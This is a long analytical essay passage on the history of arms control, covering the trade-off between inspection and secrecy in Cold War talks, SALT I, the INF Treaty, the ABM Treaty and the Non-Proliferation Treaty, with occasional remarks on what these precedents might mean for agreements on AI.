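Democracies have refused inspectors for the same reasons. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections that might have verified limits on armies and air forces, partly because its war stocks had run dangerously low. The minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defenses in the Philippines. The great powers limited their battleships between the wars, since spies could see them under construction in the dockyards, but reached no agreement on aircraft or soldiers.

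### The 1964 freeze and SALT I

Both superpowers recognized the trade-off early. A 1951 CIA estimate noted that thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". In 1959 the Soviet Union raised the same problem in a disarmament proposal to the United Nations. A secret American paper of 1963 concluded that Moscow objected to inspectors mainly because they might find targets for an attack on Soviet forces.

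The Soviet objection to on-site inspections does not seem to have been doctrinal, since Moscow accepted them in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, under which nobody would visit Soviet territory. Coe and Vaynman report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe at home, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. The public record of American offers and Soviet refusals therefore exaggerates how much the two governments differed on inspection.

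In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of intercontinental and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defenses, with inspectors visiting each country to check. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials were privately worried about them too, because Soviet visitors might learn about the design of US warheads and about devices that helped them get past defenses. The officials decided that inspections of the factories involved were against the American interest, but also that they could not tell whether Moscow was complying without more access, which ruled out an agreement either with factory inspections or without them.

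Eight years later the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, produced limits on many of the same forces without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, whose photographs American officials were by then willing to rely on. The 1964 proposal had covered missiles, which satellites could not count reliably. They could count launchers, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead. As in 1963, the two sides built the agreement around what each could see from outside the other's territory.

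The comparison does not prove that satellites made the difference. The United States had been flying photographic satellites since 1960, but after 1964 they improved and officials relied on them more. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that Moscow had another reason to reject the freeze, because it would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 the Soviet Union had largely caught up. Since better satellites and rough parity arrived in the same years, two cases are not enough to tell which mattered more.

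Maurer (2018) offers a rival account of what drives these negotiations. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that policymakers seek disarmament, stability and advantage over the adversary at the same time, and uses the Nixon administration's negotiations on missile defense as the example. Coe and Vaynman reply that even officials who want superiority should prefer to get it at lower cost, so the wish for superiority cannot by itself prevent a deal. The logic is sound, but the other side would have to be persuaded to accept inferiority, and it is hard to imagine what Washington could have offered Moscow for that in 1964. The two accounts are compatible, since monitoring could determine which agreements are possible and the pursuit of advantage could determine which of them a government wants.

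### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites were much less useful for monitoring missiles on trucks, because crews could move the launchers at night. On December 8, 1987, the superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their land-based missiles of intermediate range. These included the Soviet SS-20, which could hit targets across Europe, and the American Pershing II, which could threaten the Soviet leadership with very little warning. Without on-site inspections, the treaty would have left too much room for cheating.

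In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet officials believed the Americans would use them to study the strengths and weaknesses of other Soviet weapons. They had reason to worry, because the factory that made the SS-20 also made the SS-25, a similar-looking missile with a longer range that the treaty would allow. An inspector who opened every canister leaving the factory to look for banned SS-20s would also have examined the SS-25s.

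The Americans eventually realized that their own proposal would let Soviet inspectors into plants where the United States developed radar and stealth aircraft. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviet Union inspect the factory that made the cereal. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators narrowed the inspections. Each side could permanently monitor the exit of one missile factory and make short-notice visits elsewhere under agreed rules. For the Soviet factory, American engineers developed a type of X-ray scanner. The SS-20 and SS-25 had identical first stages but second stages of different dimensions, so the scanner was used to check the second stage through the closed canister, and it revealed almost nothing else. Soviet officials later complained that the images were several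 centimeters larger than the treaty allowed.

American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. They accepted this because the narrower inspections could detect enough cheating to deter it and were much safer for American secrets. This fits the model, in which monitoring does not have to be perfect.

The Soviet leadership had changed its mind about how much harm inspections would do. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, warned that foreigners inspecting Soviet forces in Europe would discover how weak and disorganized they were and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the old resistance to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". By 1987 Moscow was offering to let inspectors inside the missile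 factories, which was more access than Washington wanted.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the trade-off had gone from severe to mild. This was partly because of technology, since an inspector with a scanner at the gate learns less than one who can go anywhere. It was also because new leaders judged that exposure would embarrass the army without weakening the country. Khrushchev had refused inspectors partly to hide a similar weakness, but Gorbachev decided he could accept revealing it. If the severity of the trade-off depends on what leaders believe, a researcher can easily call it mild whenever they sign, which makes the argument circular. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this by citing deliberations from before the treaty, though their evidence from inside the Soviet government is thinner than the American record.

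Coe and Vaynman's three settings, Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War, involved arms races that account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. A severe trade-off arose in these arms races at least some of the time, but the 40 percent figure is not an estimate of how much arming it caused. Coe and Vaynman also chose the settings for their variety, so nobody can calculate from them how often the trade-off prevents agreements in general.

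### Upheaval as an opening

The model explains what kind of agreement is possible, but it explains less about why governments try to reach one at a particular time. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that political upheaval inside a rival state makes an agreement more likely. By upheaval she means events that might change the rival's foreign policy, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests.

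Upheaval makes the other side less sure what to expect. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its rival has strong reasons to cheat. It is fairly confident, so it sees little point in negotiating. If the rival gets a new leader and the estimate falls to 60 percent, the government still thinks its rival probably has strong reasons to cheat, but it has more reason to test whether it is wrong. In Vaynman's terms, the government has become more uncertain, because uncertainty is greatest at 50 percent.

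She describes two paths from upheaval to an agreement. In "risking", rivals that expected each other to cheat and had no agreement may now try one, with intrusive monitoring in case the old suspicion was right. In "hedging", two states were already showing restraint and had seen no need to put it in writing. Once they become less sure of each other, they sign a lightly monitored agreement, perhaps one under which they only exchange information.

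The INF Treaty is Vaynman's main example of risking. On September 10, 1987, Reagan's advisers gathered in his Miami hotel room to settle the American position on the treaty's remaining issues, with verification at the top of the list. They argued over whether the new leaders in Moscow really intended to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan in much the same way, through the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections. She thinks these doubts helped produce the treaty.

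Vaynman first tested the argument statistically in her 2014 doctoral dissertation, using data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other influences, she found that leadership changes and public unrest made an agreement more likely. The effect of both on monitoring depended on the two states' previous relations. The book adds case studies of the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

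These results cannot establish that upheaval causes agreements. An economic crisis could both bring protesters into the streets and make an arms race unaffordable, and statistical controls remove only measured influences. Several explanations also fit the INF Treaty, because Gorbachev came to power, American engineers worked on the scanner and both governments reconsidered the dangers of inspection within a few years. Even if upheaval makes an agreement more likely, the likelihood can still be low. Leadership changes and protests are common, but Vaynman counted only about 225 agreements in three centuries.

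The 1963 test ban fits neither path well. The two governments expected each other to cheat, so on Vaynman's account they should have insisted on intrusive monitoring, but they signed a treaty without it. The idea of a closed deal explains this better.

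## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and mutual vulnerability

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to defend its territory against the other's nuclear missiles, a limit that satellites made it possible to monitor. The Soviet premier considered the idea immoral when Western leaders raised it with him in 1967, and many people in Washington never liked it either.

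### Why a shield can leave both sides worse off

Suppose a country can fire 1,000 nuclear warheads at its rival, and the rival builds 100 interceptors, which are missiles that destroy warheads in flight. If each interceptor works 70 percent of the time, the defense stops about 70 warheads and 930 get through. The attacker can respond by building 70 more warheads. The interceptors still stop about 70 of the 1,070, so 1,000 get through, as many as before the rival had a defense, and both countries have spent money without becoming safer.

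Whether the attacker can keep this up depends on prices. If an interceptor works with probability *p*, the attacker has to add only *p* warheads for each interceptor. Canceling the defense is therefore cheaper than building it whenever

*p* × (cost of a warhead) < cost of an interceptor

If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of stopping a warhead, the attacker can offset the interceptors for less than they cost the defender, unless a warhead costs more than about 1.4 times as much as an interceptor. Adding warheads was also getting easier in the late 1960s, because American engineers had learned to put several on one missile and send each to a different target, using what are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. With three warheads per missile, the attacker in the example would need only 24 new missiles to make up for the hundred interceptors.

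The same interceptors would be far more useful to a country that struck first. Suppose their owner launches a surprise attack and destroys 900 of its rival's 1,000 warheads on the ground. The rival fires back with the remaining 100, the interceptors stop about 70, and 30 get through. The defense has stopped 70 percent of the retaliation, compared with 7 percent of a full attack. If the rival wants 100 warheads to land after a surprise attack, it needs 170 to survive. With one in ten surviving, that requires an arsenal of 1,700, so the rival has to add 700 warheads instead of the 70 it would need if it could launch its full arsenal.

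Some strategists concluded that two nuclear powers are safest when each could still destroy the other after suffering a surprise attack, since neither can then gain by attacking. They wanted to preserve this mutual vulnerability and saw a nationwide missile defense as a threat to it. Kissinger made part of this argument in a June 1972 briefing to members of Congress, quoted in the National Security Archive's documentary history of the treaty. He said that a limit on defenses "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems".

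*The Purposes of Arms Control* describes some scholars who reject this reasoning, either because they doubt that anyone can sort weapons into stabilizing and destabilizing ones or because they think that even a small nuclear arsenal deters so well that the exact balance hardly matters. Thirty warheads landing on cities would be a worse catastrophe than any in history. The argument for the treaty assumes that governments plan for the worst, but a government that considered thirty warheads enough of a deterrent could ignore the interceptors, and there would be no arms race for a treaty to prevent.

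### An argument that took years to win

The Soviet Union destroyed a ballistic missile in flight in a 1961 test, well before the United States did, and began building a defense around Moscow that the Americans called Galosh. Roland Timerbaev, a diplomat in the Soviet Foreign Ministry at the time, describes the leadership's position as "naively simple: defense is good, offense is evil" in his memoirs (*On Libya Antimissile defense*, 2023).

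From January 1964 American officials suggested to Soviet diplomats that both countries give up anti-ballistic missile systems, and Soviet scientists heard the same suggestion through Pugwash. Timerbaev's superior, Kirill Novikov, agreed with the Americans. He thought that an effective defense of the country was practically impossible and that trying to build one would provoke Washington into adding missiles. Around the beginning of 1966 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed a proposal for the Politburo to have the question studied. The proposal caused an uproar, and Aleksandr Shchukin, a scientist and one of the main supporters of the Soviet system, called Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times to ask him how anyone could forbid defense.

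In March 1966 Moscow told its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, to ask about limiting missile defenses and offensive missiles together. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, was unenthusiastic about combining them. But a year later, in *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), American officials told their NATO allies that the United States had proposed exploring limits on both kinds of weapon and that the Soviet Union had agreed.

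The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still disliked the idea. When British leaders raised it in London in February 1967, he objected to the American point that offensive weapons cost less than defenses, asking what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", according to notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). Yet in the same conversation he said he fully understood that one side's defenses led the other to build new offensive weapons, and that they were expensive.

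President Johnson met Kosygin that June at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey, and had his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, make the American case over lunch. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, a digest of the talks by Benjamin Read, records that Kosygin said he would agree if offensive and defensive weapons were considered together. McNamara replied that he had meant both. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin again complained that the Americans wanted to discuss "defensive systems only". He saw little chance of progress while the war in Vietnam continued. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, drawing on the historian Hal Brands, quotes his angriest reply to McNamara: "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!"

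Dobrynin later said privately that it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people. An American in Moscow reported this remark in an August 1967 letter to Secretary of State Rusk and added that the lunch had ended before McNamara finished (National Security Archive, 1967). Dobrynin also said that diplomats found it hard to argue for an agreement because opponents raised technical points that the diplomats could not dispute. The American took the opponents to be the Soviet military.

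Kosygin had a practical reason for his suspicion. He had told the British that the United States was doing less work on missile defense than the Soviet Union, and the United States was still ahead in long-range missiles. A ban on defenses alone would have stopped Soviet work on missile defense, where his country led, without affecting the American lead in long-range missiles.

Mutual vulnerability was not settled doctrine in Washington either. Nixon had campaigned in 1968 on restoring American superiority. In May 1969 Kissinger advised him that a ban on missile defenses was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation more effective. Kissinger suspected that the amount of damage the Soviet Union could do would affect a president's resolve in a crisis. Three years later he was defending a treaty that came close to banning missile defenses.

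### What had changed by 1972

By the time the two countries signed the treaty, the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles. The United States had 1,054 long-range missiles on land and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including those under construction, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), a reprint of the accompanying agreement with commentary. Moscow no longer had to fear that a deal would freeze an American lead. ChinaTalk concludes from Brands's history that serious negotiation began only once Moscow was close to parity.

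The order of events mostly supports that view. On July 1, 1968, the two governments announced that they would negotiate limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia then delayed the talks until November 1969. A commentator in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), the text of a 1968 broadcast, credited the talks to McNamara, who had spoken publicly against the "mad momentum" of the arms race. Persuasion may have helped, but it does not easily explain how Soviet demands changed. In 1967 Kosygin refused to discuss defenses by themselves, but in 1971 the Soviet delegation wanted to agree on defenses first and freeze offensive missiles afterward. The Americans insisted on negotiating both at the same time. The Soviet Union was building missiles faster than the United States, so it had less reason to hurry to limit them.

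Both governments also came to doubt that the defenses would work. CIA analysts noted in August 1970 that the Soviet Union had greatly reduced its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognized that a determined attack could overwhelm the system. Nixon had proposed an American system, Safeguard, with 12 sites. In January 1971 two members of Kissinger's staff estimated that a version with four sites, all protecting missile bases, would save about ten more missiles than no defense against the worst Soviet threat they expected by 1979. That August Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for the sites. He wanted them because the administration had already asked Congress for the money and because they put pressure on the Soviet Union.

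Congress did not want to pay for Safeguard. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 over its first phase, and Vice President Agnew had to break the tie. The next spring American negotiators offered to let each country defend only its capital, an option called NCA. Nixon and Kissinger probably expected a refusal, which would have helped them get more money from Congress, but the Soviet delegation was interested at once. Kissinger later said, "I can't understand how it happened that we accepted NCA."

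Both countries were already vulnerable to each other's missiles when they signed the treaty, so neither gave up a defense that worked. The treaty committed them to stop trying to end this vulnerability with defenses. The vulnerability existed before the agreement, which matters for anyone who hopes a treaty could create similar restraint in AI.

In November 1971 the Soviet delegation proposed that the agreement explicitly rule out defending "the territory of the country". Shchukin, who had asked Timerbaev how anyone could forbid defense, presented the proposal. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, called it "evidence" that Moscow had accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. But his delegation had noticed that such a broad promise might also have been meant to help Moscow avoid the detailed limits on radars and future technology that Washington wanted. The proposal shows that the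 Soviet government would accept being defenseless, but it may not show that it had adopted the American theory.

### What the two sides signed

American and Soviet delegates worked out much of the final compromise in April 1972, on a flight back from cross-country skiing in Lapland. Three of them, one American and two Soviet, had been settling difficult points in informal meetings for months. The two Soviets secretly wore recording devices to these meetings so that their military could be sure they gave nothing away. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty in Moscow on May 26.

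The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972, available in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. An agreed statement required the centers of the two areas to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow and the United States kept one at a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but Congress soon closed the American site.

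Most of the treaty's detail was meant to prevent a country from preparing a nationwide defense under cover of a permitted one. The treaty limited the number, size and location of radars, because a country that already had the radars for a larger system would have less left to build if it broke out of the agreement. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the radar limits lowered the chance that a cheater would succeed before the other side could react. The parties also promised not to develop, test or deploy missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, and not to give their anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles.

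Weapons that nobody had built yet were a harder problem. American negotiators worried that one side might use lasers, for instance, to get around the treaty. Shchukin objected that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown". In early 1972 the two sides agreed in a separate statement to discuss limits if either of them created defenses "based on other physical principles" that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars.

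Article XII relied on national technical means of monitoring, the satellites and sensors each side already used to watch the other. Each side promised not to interfere with these systems or deliberately conceal anything to defeat them, but neither had to change its existing construction practices. This was still a closed deal in Coe and Vaynman's terms, though the promise not to conceal went further than the test ban.

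Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise suspicious activities, exchange information voluntarily and agree on how to dismantle banned equipment. The commission had no power to judge or punish, but it gave each side a way to ask about an ambiguous radar or missile test before deciding that the other had cheated.

### The limits on offensive missiles

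On the same day Nixon and Brezhnev signed the other product of SALT I, an Interim Agreement that froze missile launchers for five years. It contained these numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for long-range missiles on land, at signing | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines, at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Launchers on submarines, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

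Either side could reach the higher submarine figures only by dismantling older launchers. Kissinger argued that American bases in Western Europe made up for the smaller number of American submarines. The United States was also ahead in multiple warheads, which the agreement did not limit. A country could therefore keep its launchers frozen while putting several warheads where it had previously had one. In 1969 Kissinger had advised Nixon against banning multiple warheads because the United States might need the extra warheads to retaliate. After SALT I the two governments agreed in principle that each could have 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads (Aerospace Corporation, 2021, document on the follow-on talks).

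This omission weakens the claim that limiting defenses would restrain offense. A graph in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) shows the Soviet warhead stockpile growing until the mid-1980s, more than a decade after the treaty. Growth might have been even faster if each side had faced a nationwide defense. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (*Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2017) credits the treaty with helping make later reductions possible, and the first deep reductions came while it was in force. But the buildup continued without large defenses to overcome, so something besides missile defense was driving it.

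### Did Nixon's officials want stability or an advantage?

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, did not want to preserve mutual vulnerability. Maurer shows that they expected American electronics, computing and precision manufacturing to produce a far better missile defense than the Soviet Union could build. By late 1969 they had concluded that Congress would not fund it soon. They then supported a strict treaty because it would limit the Soviet Union to as few sites as Congress would allow the United States.

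When senators seemed willing in 1970 to fund more sites around missile fields, Laird and Packard regretted the offer they had supported. In March 1971 the American delegation proposed four sites for the United States and one for the Soviet Union, which Soviet delegates thought was absurd. Washington reduced its demand to three to one and then to two to one. The Pentagon then wanted to place thousands of short-range interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow site. Nixon and Kissinger refused because they had decided that Moscow would accept only equality.

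Laird and Packard still got some of what they wanted, since the United States could continue its research and keep testing at agreed ranges. A complete ban on defenses would have been easier to verify, so the officials most eager for an advantage accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating in order to keep these options. They and their allies also insisted on a right to withdraw, which Soviet negotiators and the American supporters of stability considered unnecessary. In Maurer's view, the treaty satisfied both groups in Washington because the supporters of stability got limits immediately, while those seeking an advantage could wait for better technology and a friendlier Congress.

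The documents make clear what Laird and Packard hoped for, but it is less clear how far their hopes shaped the treaty, since Moscow rejected every unequal number they proposed. Packard's position was also not entirely consistent with those hopes. In August 1971 he supported restrictions on futuristic defenses, although he expected the United States to excel in that area. The Joint Chiefs opposed the restrictions. Maurer calls the evidence on Soviet motives limited and mixed.

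A treaty can count as cooperation even if each side signs it hoping to come out ahead. Schelling and Halperin define arms control without reference to potential enemies' reasons for working together, and a treaty that required enemies to give up their rivalry first would be of little use to them. Two governments can also both be glad to sign while disagreeing about who will gain in the long run.

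A more damaging objection is that neither side sacrificed much. The Senate had nearly rejected Safeguard, and the Soviet Union had already cut back its plans for Moscow. The skeptics in Vaynman's account would expect the treaty merely to record what both sides would have done anyway, but it is doubtful that both would have stopped without it. Johnson had wanted to avoid an expensive race in defenses but feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. By 1971 Laird and Packard were convinced that Congress would eventually fund four sites, twice as many as the treaty allowed. The treaty gave each government a reason to resist its own advocates of missile defense, because it could point out that the other side was bound too. That mattered, though less than if either side had given up a weapon its military was sure it needed.

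### The American withdrawal

The treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but either party could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. Shortly before signing, the Americans warned that they might withdraw if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. The United States stayed in the treaty even though the two countries missed that deadline.

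In the 1980s the Reagan administration tried to loosen the treaty without leaving it. Its lawyers argued that the text allowed tests of the space-based defenses Reagan wanted to develop. The Clinton administration went back to the stricter reading and later asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could build a limited defense. Russia refused. On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice of US withdrawal, and the treaty ended six months later. The Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* reports that within days workers broke ground on a missile defense site in Alaska, construction that the treaty had banned.

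Bush's advisers considered the treaty a relic of the Cold War and said the United States needed defenses against countries such as North Korea and Iraq. Many American conservatives also thought the technology was finally good enough to test and deploy seriously. Maurer describes the withdrawal as the natural outcome of what Laird and Packard had planned, since the treaty had held back Soviet defenses while American research continued. He may credit them with too much foresight, since they could hardly have expected the Soviet Union to disappear.

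The treaty lasted almost thirty years, through the end of détente and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Russia could still have destroyed the United States in 2002, so mutual vulnerability was not enough to preserve the treaty. It lasted until Americans with the power to end it thought they had more to gain from building defenses than from preventing Russia from building them. The Soviet Union violated the treaty by building a radar in Siberia, which it later tore down, but it was the United States, a democracy, that withdrew, legally and with proper notice. This record fits poorly with the idea that only autocracies make unreliable partners.

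The original theory predicts that Russia would have responded with more warheads. Instead, Washington and Moscow signed another agreement, New START, which took effect in 2011. This is only a weak test of the theory, because the new American defense was aimed at small arsenals and Russia had a large one. China's arsenal was much smaller and therefore more exposed. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate that China's buildup has added a few hundred warheads to the world total in the past three years. This fits the theory, although Beijing may have other reasons for the buildup. The Trump administration now proposes to put interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty would have forbidden.

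## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a shared interest in keeping others out

The test ban and the ABM Treaty restricted what the superpowers did with their own weapons, but in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 they kept their weapons and agreed to stop other countries from getting any. Rivals should find this kind of agreement easier, because neither has to worry much about falling behind the other. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) compares three early attempts at nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow, and concludes that cooperation is more likely when neither side expects the other to gain more from it. Three cases are too few to prove this, but the only lasting success among them, the understanding that led to the NPT, fits. Even so, the treaty took more than five years to negotiate, largely because of West Germany.

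### West Germany and the NATO fleet

In February 1963 Robert McNamara told President Kennedy to expect eight more countries to have nuclear weapons within ten years. A month later Kennedy warned publicly that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 nuclear-armed countries. Some of the likely candidates were American allies, and West Germany worried both superpowers.

Washington's remedy was the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of warships that would carry nuclear missiles and mixed crews from several NATO countries. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) explains that the Americans hoped a share in NATO's weapons would keep West Germany from wanting its own. Soviet leaders expected the opposite. In April 1963, Ambassador Dobrynin predicted that West Germany would first get the fleet's members to decide by majority instead of unanimously,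 which would end the American veto.

Moscow objected less to NATO's existing nuclear arrangements. The United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries, whose forces had aircraft and missiles that could deliver them, but the weapons stayed in American custody unless the president released them in a war. Khrushchev told his own allies in October 1963 that he could accept this, so long as a treaty restrained the "West German revanchists". The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, protested and wanted the treaty to ban multinational nuclear forces by name. Unlike Khrushchev, Gomułka did not mind China getting the bomb, which he thought would weaken the United States.

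China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964, two days after Khrushchev fell from power. The test gave Washington and Moscow a reason to hurry the NPT talks, which were already under way. The Americans had shown Moscow a three-article draft eighteen months earlier. Moscow had helped the Chinese program before the two communist powers fell out. China's growing program was one of several crises that left President Johnson little patience for arguments about the proposed NATO nuclear fleet.

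### The wording of Articles I and II

In August 1965 the United States proposed a treaty that would forbid nuclear powers to transfer weapons "into the national control" of other states. A fleet under joint control could still have been legal. The Soviet draft a month later denied other states any right to "participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons, which would have ruled out the fleet and possibly NATO's existing arrangements. Spurgeon Keeny, on the National Security Council staff, saw a possible trade in which Moscow would drop the language against the existing arrangements if Washington dropped the fleet.

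In December 1964 Johnson had stopped pressing the allies to join the proposed NATO nuclear fleet, and leaked his own classified instructions so that Moscow and the fleet's supporters in the State Department would notice. NATO defense ministers instead set up a committee in which West Germany could help plan nuclear strategy without owning any weapons. By September 1966 the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, was telling Johnson that nobody expected a joint force any longer. That month American and Soviet negotiators spent a week at a New York hotel working on a common text for the treaty.

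Article I forbids a nuclear-weapon state to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". This includes alliances, so the treaty ruled out the proposed NATO nuclear fleet. But the article does not mention joint planning, training or allied aircraft, and NATO could continue its existing arrangements. Article II forbids other states to receive nuclear weapons or make their own. In Alberque's view, Moscow gave up its larger aim of weakening NATO in return for a guarantee that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime. Russia kept to this understanding until 2014, when it began to accuse NATO of violating the treaty.

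On August 24, 1967, the two governments submitted identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva, but they left the article on inspections blank. Several American allies belonged to Euratom, a Western European body with its own inspectors, and did not want the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to take over. Moscow did not want those countries to inspect themselves. The eventual compromise let the Euratom countries deal with the IAEA as a group.

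The United States and the Soviet Union had a joint draft of the treaty by March 11, 1968, according to a declassified U.S. State Department history, which has a chapter on nine "problem countries". Six of them (Australia, Brazil, Israel, Italy, Japan and West Germany) were allies or friends of the United States. Another was Romania, a Soviet bloc member whose leaders refused that spring to join a common Warsaw Pact statement, according to the Wilson Center. Each superpower was pressing its own friends to accept a text it had written with its enemy. Both signed the treaty on July 1, 1968.

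### What the other countries got in return

| Article | Applies to | Main obligation or right |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, or help other states to get them |
| II | All other members | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members | To accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, of their civilian nuclear material |
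| IV | Everyone | A right to peaceful nuclear technology, and a duty to help share it |
| VI | Everyone | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |

A nuclear-weapon state is one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China and France qualified, although neither joined until 1992.

The treaty avoided the superpowers' old dispute over inspections because it did not require either of them to admit inspectors. In 1965 the Soviets had suggested leaving verification to the two countries' intelligence services. Dean Rusk replied that this would suit only Moscow. He said the Soviets already got 97 percent of what they needed from the openness of American society, another 2 percent because officials in Washington could not "keep their mouths shut", and the last 1 percent from spies.

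IAEA inspectors check that governments are not diverting civilian material to weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, but the agency cannot punish anyone. The agency also does not catch everything. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and the inspectors came afterward.

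American officials knew that the terms were lopsided. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* quotes them on other countries' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Those countries wanted the nuclear powers to accept obligations too, but the main one, Article VI, sets no deadline. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), American officials also saw a loophole that would let a country legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", with everything ready for a bomb, and then withdraw.

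### The treaty as collusion

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the NPT had to be both a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else and a grand bargain that most countries accepted freely. Scholars used to explain it as one or the other. Most governments would rather forgo the bomb than live in a world where many countries have it, but a few want it regardless, and somebody has to stop them. One superpower cannot easily do that alone, because a country under American pressure could turn to Moscow, and Moscow would gain a client. So each superpower has to refrain from exploiting the other's efforts. The superpowers can police the holdouts only because there are so few.

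Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states. They think the superpowers could have pursued a treaty in the 1950s, but each then saw advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. Both changed their minds when France and China became more difficult allies after getting the bomb. Coe and Vaynman also examined how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply with the treaty. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

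In *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of historians' responses (Maddux, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti agrees that the superpowers colluded but doubts the explanation. He thinks Moscow's main concern was always Germany, and that once each superpower could devastate the other, both needed to stabilize Europe. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticize it. Washington was no more consistent. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it needed Pakistan's help, and Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, said the administration still objected to the Pakistani nuclear program but would set that objection aside "for the time being".

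The order of events supports Nuti on Germany, since Khrushchev was willing to accept a treaty a year before the Chinese test. If the superpowers agreed because they both disliked the spread of a dangerous technology, Washington and Beijing might do the same with AI. If they agreed because Moscow feared one particular country that Washington could restrain, the precedent is much narrower, and AI has no obvious equivalent of West Germany.

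Rivalry also limited what the United States and the Soviet Union could enforce. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that countries outside the treaty could evade pressure while there were two superpowers, and that American non-proliferation policy grew much stronger once there was only one.

### Nine nuclear powers and a failed conference

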